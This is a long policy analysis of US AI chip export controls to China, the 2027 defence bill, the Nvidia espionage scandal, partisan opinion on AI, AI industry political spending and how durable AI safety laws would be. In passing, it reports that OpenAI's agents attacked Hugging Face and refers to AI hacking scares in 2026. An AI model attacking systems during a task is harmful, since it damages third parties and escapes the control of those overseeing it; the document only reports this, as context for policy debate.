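The United States has been increasingly restricting China's access to advanced chips since 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. The policy began in Trump's first term, and Biden expanded it. Its legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence to export sensitive technology. The department decides which chips need a licence and how readily to grant one, so a president can loosen the controls without asking Congress.

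Trump first tightened export controls on AI chips. In 2025 his administration banned sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market after Biden restricted its better ones in 2023, but it lifted the ban that July. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on China, objected that the H20 was still much better than anything Chinese companies could make in quantity. He wanted to limit exports to chips only slightly better than those China could produce itself, according to the Tom's Hardware article *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. In August Trump agreed to let Nvidia and its rival AMD sell certain chips to China if the government received 15% of the revenue.

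In October the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, by Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, as part of the yearly defence bill (NDAA). It would have let American buyers purchase advanced AI chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. Negotiators removed it from the final bill after the White House opposed it, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). Banks later said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it.

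On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is much more powerful than the H20, and American AI companies were still using it. Reuters' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* calls the decision a marked break with Biden's policy and with Trump's own first-term policy.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the restrictions had not slowed China and that Chinese customers would not accept weaker chips. Supporters of chip sales to China also say a ban helps Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei by removing their best competitor. Moolenaar replied that Huawei's apparent progress came from a chip it had obtained illegally from foreign suppliers through shell companies, and that its next chip, made in China, would probably be worse. That would mean the controls were working when Trump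 relaxed them.

The Commerce Department put the decision into a rule on 13 January 2026. Its default had been to deny licences for these chips. It would now consider each application separately, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Applicants had to show that the sale would not reduce the supply of chips for American customers, that the Chinese buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips (Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026)). The government would also take 25% of the revenue.

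Eight days later the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, despite White House opposition (Roll Call, 2026). The committee's Republican chair, Brian Mast of Florida, had written the bill to give Congress a say over chip sales, as it has over large arms sales. The committee's version would also have banned sales to China of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least two years (Bloomberg Government, *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win*, 2026). Sacks endorsed a post accusing the bill of limiting Trump's authority, and Mast dismissed such criticism as Nvidia's talking points.

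### The licensing records

On 19 November 2026 Mast's committee published the Commerce Department's licensing decisions from December 2025 to May 2026. The Export Control Reform Act normally keeps such information confidential but lets the committee release it in the national interest, as Goel explains in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*.

Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell Chinese companies 3.4 million chips, and the department had approved about 879,000, or 26%. Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and BYD for 4,000, which together make up 31% of the approved chips. By the time the committee published the records, all four companies were on a Pentagon list of businesses with alleged links to China's military, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

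That share makes the department look more careless than it may have been. Only Tencent was on the list when the department approved the licences, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. The Pentagon had added the other three in February, quickly withdrawn the listing, and restored it in June. Counting only Tencent, the share was 17%. The department also approved only about 8% of the 950,000 chips that Alibaba's suppliers wanted to sell it. But Tencent had been on the list since January 2025 and received everything it had asked for.

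None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and a Commerce official told Mast's committee in July that very few had shipped since. Nvidia then earned $2.4 billion from selling H200s to China in the three months to October, about 2.2% of its data centre revenue, before it stopped shipping them.

### The Nvidia scandal and the 2027 defence bill

On 29 October 2026 The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a woman close to Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. She was a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that bought many of Nvidia's chips and had already been accused of helping to supply restricted ones to China. Huang acknowledged an affair with her on 8 November and resigned four days later. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed it to, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy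 Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

China denies the espionage allegation, and Huang says he does not believe it. The dispute over chips does not depend on whether the allegation is true. Commerce agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Times reported that the case was transferred after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. It restricted exports to Megaspeed only on the day Huang returned to his job.

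Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). He believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to anyone it thought would divert them, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*. The committee's Republican chair, Tim Scott of South Carolina, and its senior Democrat, Warren, both accused him of endangering national security.

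By then three chip bills were close to becoming law as part of the NDAA for fiscal 2027. The Senate's version already included all three, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), but the version the House had passed had no comparable provisions. On 3 December, shortly before Huang testified, Scott became the last of the lawmakers whose approval negotiators needed to agree to include them. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, describes what they would do:

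- **The AI OVERWATCH Act** would ban sales of chips as good as Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also try to stop Chinese AI companies from using such chips remotely in foreign data centres.
- **The Chip Security Act** would have the Commerce Department require a way to track exported AI chips, by location or by inventory, so that buyers could not secretly pass them to China.
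- **The MATCH Act** would restrict sales to China of the machines that make chips. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, and then apply the limits to foreign companies directly.

Lau and colleagues describe a revised AI OVERWATCH Act with a permanent ban instead of an 18-month one. By early December, negotiators had not released a final text that would settle the length of the ban. Both chambers then had to pass the defence bill before it went to Trump. His administration had helped draft parts of the chip provisions but had not endorsed them by mid-November. Trump has often said that China should not get Blackwell chips.

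A former congressman argued against the three bills in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he voted for a defence bill that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, and the American industry lost business. He fears the same would happen with chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

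The satellite case shows that export controls can create competitors. But Huawei's sales also grew while Washington was approving exports of the H200, so the controls can't fully explain that growth. The former congressman also cites the industry's warning that tracking chips might not be feasible. Nvidia weakened that objection the week Huang testified by announcing that it would require some foreign customers to use software that can locate its chips.

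### Why agreement on chips does not extend to testing models

Three senators could vote for the AI OVERWATCH Act for different reasons. One might want to keep the United States ahead of China, another might fear that anyone with enough chips could train a dangerous model, and the third might think Nvidia has put profit before the country. If a new bill let the Commerce Department delay OpenAI's next model for 90 days while officials tested it, the senator who wants to beat China would probably vote against it, because the delay would affect an American company and not a Chinese one. The senator who fears dangerous models would probably vote for it, and the critic of Nvidia could go either way.

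People with very different views of AI can support chip controls because the controls don't require American developers to change their models. They may help those developers, who compete with Chinese companies for the same chips. Chipmakers bear most of the cost, but China was a small part of Nvidia's data centre business in 2026. Congress also doesn't need to create a new regulator, since the Commerce Department has controlled exports for decades.

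Chip controls do little about the danger from American models. If China had received no Nvidia chips, OpenAI's agents could still have attacked Hugging Face. Effective controls weaken one objection to testing, because a longer lead over China leaves more time for it, but that won't persuade people who favor speed and want to keep the whole lead.

### Competing explanations for what lasted

The legal form of Biden's policies explains how Trump could end them, but not which ones he chose to end. He revoked the executive order immediately but left the memorandum in place for 16 months, though he could have revoked it just as easily. The AI Safety Institute survived even though no statute protected it. The AI Diffusion Rule should have been harder to undo than an executive order, but officials stopped enforcing it. None of the six policies was a statute, so this change of president is not evidence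 of how well a statute on AI safety would have lasted.

Security framing did not reliably protect a policy either. Trump dropped the reporting requirement in Biden's executive order along with the order's social policies, although the requirement was based on defence law. His administration also dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, which was designed as a security measure, within four months. Trump later relaxed limits on exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, which China experts in both parties had defended on security grounds.

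The framing had more effect on the form policies took afterwards. Officials removed "safety" from the testing centre's name but kept the centre, and when Trump returned to testing in 2026, he gave the main role to the NSA. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a civil liberties group, told the Associated Press that the administration treats model safety as a security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion. Supporters of safeguards who use security language to win over Republicans may therefore get testing that the public can't check.

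The best explanation for the events of 2025 is that the new administration kept the policies it found useful. The testing centre, CAISI, cost little, could not delay a release, and gave the government information about both American and Chinese models. The reporting duty, by contrast, imposed work on companies Trump had promised to free from regulation, and the AI Diffusion Rule limited the foreign sales he wanted to promote. Trump's July 2025 Action Plan gave CAISI several jobs months before the hacking scares of 2026, so the case that he found it useful doesn't rest only on hindsight.

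New events better explain what changed in 2026. Until Mythos, Trump had shown little interest in reviewing models before release. He then signed an order on such reviews and blocked a model. Events also seem to have helped the chip bills. In 2025 the White House and Nvidia persuaded negotiators to remove the GAIN AI Act from the defence bill. In September 2026 Nvidia and AMD again asked the administration to get chip limits removed from the defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. By December they appeared to have failed.

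Support for these bills came before the scandal. Mast's committee voted 42 to 2 in January, and the Senate added the AI OVERWATCH Act to its defence bill in July. The scandal may have made congressional leaders less willing to drop the provisions for Nvidia's sake, but Democrats won both chambers in the same weeks, so it is hard to say how much of the change the scandal caused.

If Trump signs the chip provisions, a later president who wanted more sales to China could not revoke them without Congress. That president could still stop enforcing them, as Trump's officials did with the AI Diffusion Rule. Congress would have some ways to notice, since the Export Control Reform Act lets a House committee publish licensing decisions. No similar law lets Congress publish the government's tests of frontier models.

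## Whether AI safety is becoming a party issue

If Democrats come to stand for AI safety rules and Republicans for repealing them, each new government could undo the last one's work, as Donald Trump undid Joe Biden's executive order on AI in 2025. Signs of such a split were mixed in late 2026. Democrats had won Congress and were planning AI laws that Trump might veto, but some Republicans had just joined them in a new caucus on AI safety.

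### Whether opinion follows power

Most pollsters ask about AI at most once a year, so their polls can't show when the parties began to move apart. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) describes a survey that has run every day since 18 April 2024. A program recruits 11 people a day at random from about 90,000 American users of Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They rate their agreement with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence" on a seven-point scale, which Jones scores from −3 to +3. By 31 May 2026, 8,551 people had taken part.

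Average support was 0.99 over the first 30 days and 0.46 over the last 30. Jones estimates that it rose by about 0.4 points a year until April 2025, then fell by about one point a year.

Republicans' average support overtook Democrats' in December 2024, a month after their party won the White House and both chambers of Congress, and stayed higher. Jones offers three speculative explanations. People may be keener on a powerful new technology when their own party controls the federal government. Republicans may have liked AI more as it became a bigger business, and Democrats may have liked it less because they associated it with Elon Musk.

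The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, because it covers only one transfer of power and all of these changes came at about the same time. It also samples only eleven people a day, or about 335 a month, perhaps 140 of them Democrats and 100 Republicans. If answers within each party typically differ from that party's average by 1.7 points, chance alone could produce a monthly gap of about 0.4 points between the parties. The crossover could therefore have come somewhat earlier or later than December 2024, but the long-term divergence is statistically clear.

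A bigger limitation is that Jones asks about developing AI, not about safety rules. A Republican who wants to beat China can support further development and still want the government to test models first. Six months after the parties' positions crossed in Jones's data, Pew found them almost equally concerned about AI. Users of Prolific are also not a representative sample of Americans, and the published results end before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

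The hypothesis will be hard to test in 2027, when Democrats control Congress and a Republican is president. The evidence for it would be much stronger if a Democrat became president in January 2029 and Democrats' support for AI then rose above Republicans'. That pattern would make safeguards harder to pass, because the party with the power to pass them would tend to be the one whose voters were more supportive of AI.

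### The Democrats' plans

Democrats won 260 of the 435 House seats, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. Republicans had 173 and were likely to win the remaining two in Louisiana runoffs due on 12 December. If every member votes, Democrats will need 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto.

The Democrats' agenda for their first 100 days focuses on living costs and investigating the Trump administration, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). But Chuck Schumer's spokeswoman told the Associated Press that AI would also be a top priority. In the AP story that WFTV carried, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, said his party had a "two-year audition" before the presidential election to show it could deliver affordability, accountability and AI safety. A Republican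 could easily conclude from this that helping to pass an AI law would help Democrats win the White House.

Democrats have not agreed on who should write that law, a dispute that is more about committees' power than party. Hickenlooper wants a special Senate committee on AI. Some incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against a similar panel in their chamber to protect their own authority, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. Ted Cruz, who will lose his chairmanship of the Commerce Committee in January, said it "makes no sense" to take AI away from existing committees.

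### The four partisan triggers in late 2026

Whether lawmakers agree in 2027 depends partly on the four partisan triggers that Jacobson and colleagues identified: how sponsors define the problem, which policy tool they choose, which groups take part and which policy subsystem the issue falls under.

Members of the new AI safety caucus define the problem as catastrophic misuse, loss of control and threats to national security. Schumer's spokeswoman also included risks to workers and consumers. That wider definition may attract more voters, but it adds subjects the parties already disagree on.

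The parties differ more over policy tools. In November, House Republicans proposed four bills on AI and cybersecurity. One would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks that involve AI. The board could not regulate anyone, and its findings would not make anyone liable, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. Many Democrats and some Republicans want mandatory tests. One of those Republicans, Mike Lawler of New York, introduced the American AI Security Act with Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, on 10 November.

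Their bill would go much further than their earlier one on AI agents. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to examine a model for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological threats, and could take 30 more. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

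The groups involved don't divide strictly by party, because state legislators of both parties want to keep their power to regulate AI. In June 2026, 203 of them from 42 states opposed a three-year freeze on state AI laws. One of them, Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, had proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A state House committee approved it without dissent. The White House then told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

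In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary, 69.5% to 30.5%. Voters may have chosen him for other reasons, but opposing the White House on AI did not stop him from winning. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that he plans to reintroduce the bill. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to Congress and let states handle issues such as fraud and children's safety.

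The last trigger may cause more trouble in 2027. When Congress treats AI as part of cybersecurity, members of both parties can support new protections. But Democrats plan to investigate Nvidia, the administration's decisions on chip exports and federal agencies' use of AI for surveillance. If AI becomes part of a fight over Trump's conduct, Republicans will have a reason to defend him whatever they think about the technology. Chip exports are a partial exception, because Republicans such as Brian Mast have also criticised the administration's record.

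### The FRONTIER Act and the new caucus

The strongest evidence of division comes from the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had sponsored together. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a new version that would change the preemption clause from a ceiling to a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A floor would let states keep laws that are more protective than the federal law, while a ceiling would not.

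Trahan would also add audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. He may still accept them, or the two may compromise.

Obernolte hoped the House would pass his AI bill from the summer before Democrats took control on 3 January, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Each sponsor had more to gain from acting while their own party controlled the House. But a bill that passes the House with only Democratic votes will still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and then Trump's signature.

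Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, also rejects a federal ceiling on state AI rules. In late 2025 he said federal rules could replace state ones once Congress had set a reasonable standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). He still wants to pass his kill switch bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, before the current Congress ends.

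Moran also co-chairs the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with two Democrats, George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia. Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (2026) lists 21 Democrats and eight Republicans as founding members, including the three co-chairs. The caucus plans to support bipartisan bills and arrange briefings by developers, officials and outside experts after serious AI incidents.

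The caucus's eight Republicans are a small share of the more than 200 in the House, and three of them represent Utah. The caucus has no power over bills, and its members disagree about what to do. Greg Casar wants to ban superintelligence, while Obernolte wants a single national standard that would help companies. Still, Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, calls the number of Republicans notable given the White House's opposition to regulating AI. They joined after an election in which Democrats had campaigned on the subject, when it would have been easier to stay out.

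Cruz told the Associated Press that he hoped the parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress. He risks little by saying this, and his talks with Amy Klobuchar had stalled two months earlier. But he could be one of the four Republicans whom Democrats need, and he is still willing to call the risk catastrophic after Trump called AI takeover a hoax.

Democrats could also try to win over the White House by building on the legislative framework it published in March. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested this to AP, though he doubted that such a bill would satisfy all of the voters' concerns. A bill based on the framework might also pass without requiring anyone to test a frontier model.

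### Money from the AI industry

AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups linked to the industry before the midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Much of the money went to super PACs, committees that report their finances to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) and can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

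Two rival networks received most of the attention. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national set of AI rules. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stronger safeguards. FEC records show $125 million in funding for Leading the Future, while Public First Action raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Some of that money could not go to campaigns, because Anthropic stipulated that a nonprofit associated with Public First could not spend the company's donations on elections, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

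Sledge found from FEC records that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that on the race of Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who co-authored New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future opposed him and Public First supported him. Bores lost the Democratic primary, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters rejected the cause.

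By late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest expenditure on such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Her Democratic opponent, who called her "Data Center Darline," won. Most Republicans backed by either network lost in the closest races.

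Both networks run one arm for each party, so they can have allies whichever party wins. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found an ad praising a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA" and another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Donors who pay for both kinds of ad don't need either party to control AI policy, so their spending works against a party split on the issue, even when it also works against regulation.

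Leading the Future also supported Obernolte in his June primary, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. His version of the FRONTIER Act would provide part of the national standard the group wants, and Trahan's changes would weaken that part.

### What advocates can learn from climate change

People who campaign for AI safety disagree about how to keep it from becoming one party's issue. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argues that advocates should keep quiet about unrelated causes, though it accepts that AI safety requires political fights over matters such as treaties and licensing. It uses the analogy of an astronomer who discovers an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth and warns Congress, but keeps posting about zoning reform between interviews. Even if she is right about zoning, people start to doubt that she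 believes in the asteroid.

The essay's main cautionary example is climate change, which became partisan even though campaigners appealed to everyone's interest in a liveable planet. The essay gives two reasons. First, limits on fossil fuels threatened particular industries, which spent heavily to make climate action look left-wing. Second, the proposed solutions, such as regulation and international agreements, resembled things the left already wanted, and activists strengthened that association by taking up many other left-wing causes. The essay therefore recommends that AI safety groups stay formally nonpartisan and recruit supporters in both parties.

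One reader replied that the left is a more natural ally because it already distrusts the companies, and that avoiding the left encouraged people worried about AI to join the companies and help them race. Others answered that much of the left thinks AI doesn't work, which is hard to reconcile with a fear that it will become too powerful. Another reader thought the climate comparison was too simple because some right-wing movements have environmental aims. This reader expected AI safety to split nationalists from internationalists rather than left from right. Signs of such a split appeared in September, when Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both called for curbs on AI but disagreed about working with China.

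Jones also warns that AI could become politicised in the way climate science did, but the comparison has limits. AI companies disagree with each other about regulation, and one of the largest has given tens of millions of dollars to a group that wants more of it. Leading the Future supports both Democrats and Republicans, so it has not tried to make AI safety a purely left-wing cause. Many Republican voters already think AI is moving too fast. These conditions could change if Congress came close to passing a law that would cost the companies a lot of money.

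The essay also exaggerates how much advocates can control. Even if they stay silent about immigration, they can't stop Hickenlooper from making AI safety part of a presidential campaign or Trump from attacking it. Some advocates conclude that AI will become partisan as more voters care about it, and that it is better to pass laws before then.

### Why some reforms last

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happened to major American reforms after Congress passed them. He argues that a reform lasts when it removes the institutions that could bring back the old policy, and when people and companies make investments that depend on the new one.

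After Congress voted in 1978 to stop controlling airline fares and routes, it abolished the agency that had controlled them, and airlines built new route networks that made sense only in a free market. In the tax reform of 1986, by contrast, Congress removed many tax breaks in return for lower rates, but its committees could still create new ones, and no industry had much to lose if they did. Congress added many tax breaks back over the following years.

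AI safety rules are more like the tax reform, because they mainly benefit the public, and people are unlikely to notice a catastrophe that didn't happen. But a law could create businesses that depend on it. The private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would lose their market if Congress repealed it. Developers that had already paid for safety teams and audits might also oppose repeal, because it would let new competitors avoid those costs. However, verifiers might defend any test that brought in fees, even one that no longer measured anything useful.

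Congress can also limit later presidents directly. On 1 December 2026 it sent Trump a bill he had strongly supported, which covers permits for energy and other projects. One of its most disputed parts restricts the federal government's ability to revoke permits granted by earlier administrations, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026). An AI law could similarly stop later presidents from withdrawing approval from a model that had passed its review, unless new evidence showed it was dangerous. Developers would then have a reason to want the review system to survive.

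### State laws

The FRONTIER Act's original preemption clause targeted the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

A president can't repeal a state law, and when a developer publishes a safety plan to comply with California's law, anyone can read it. But Democrats control all three state governments, so these laws are poor evidence that Republicans would accept similar rules, and a law in Republican-controlled Utah would be better evidence.

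States can also weaken their AI laws without any federal statute. Federal pressure on them continued after Trump's December 2025 order, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that laws like Colorado's AI Act are invalid where they conflict with federal regulation. Colorado had already replaced its act with a weaker one before any court ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

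### What a president could undo in January 2029

The legal form of a policy largely determines what a new president can do without anyone else's agreement.

| Form of policy | What the president could do alone | What the president could not do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Revoke it on the first day | Stop Congress from putting the same policy into a statute, except by veto |
| Statute | Enforce it weakly and appoint officials who dislike it | Repeal it |
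| Office created by law | Replace its leaders and leave posts empty | Abolish it |
| Yearly funding | Propose a cut | Lawfully make the cut without Congress |
| State law | Sue the state and try to withhold federal money | Repeal the law or override it |
| Rules that an industry depends on | Weaken enforcement and face the industry's opposition | Give companies back what they invested |

A president who wanted stricter AI rules would face the same limits. They could revoke Trump's order against state AI laws on their first day in office, but would need Congress to pass a law requiring licences for frontier models.

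Suppose Congress passes a law in 2027 that makes developers submit frontier models for review, lets the commerce secretary block dangerous ones, and writes the government's testing centre into statute. Suppose also that the president who takes office on 20 January 2029 has promised to end AI safety rules.

That afternoon the president revokes Trump's order on voluntary testing and drops his accord with the companies. The review law stays, because repealing it would normally take 60 votes in the Senate. But the new commerce secretary never blocks a model, and if the law only permits the secretary to do so, a court is unlikely to intervene. Congress could make the law harder to ignore by setting deadlines, requiring the centre to publish its results, and letting states or injured people sue.

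The testing centre would be safe from abolition but could still be underfunded. The bill that Vedomosti describes would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029. If those are fiscal years, the last one ends on 30 September 2029, eight months into the new president's term. Congress would also have to approve the money each year and could give the centre much less. The president could threaten to veto a spending bill that gave it more.

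The choice between a floor and a ceiling would matter most at this point. If the 2027 law set a floor, California could keep enforcing its stricter rules while the commerce secretary did nothing. A ceiling would already have removed those rules, and developers could face weak federal enforcement with little to replace it. Under the original FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could still sue developers but could not suspend a dangerous model.
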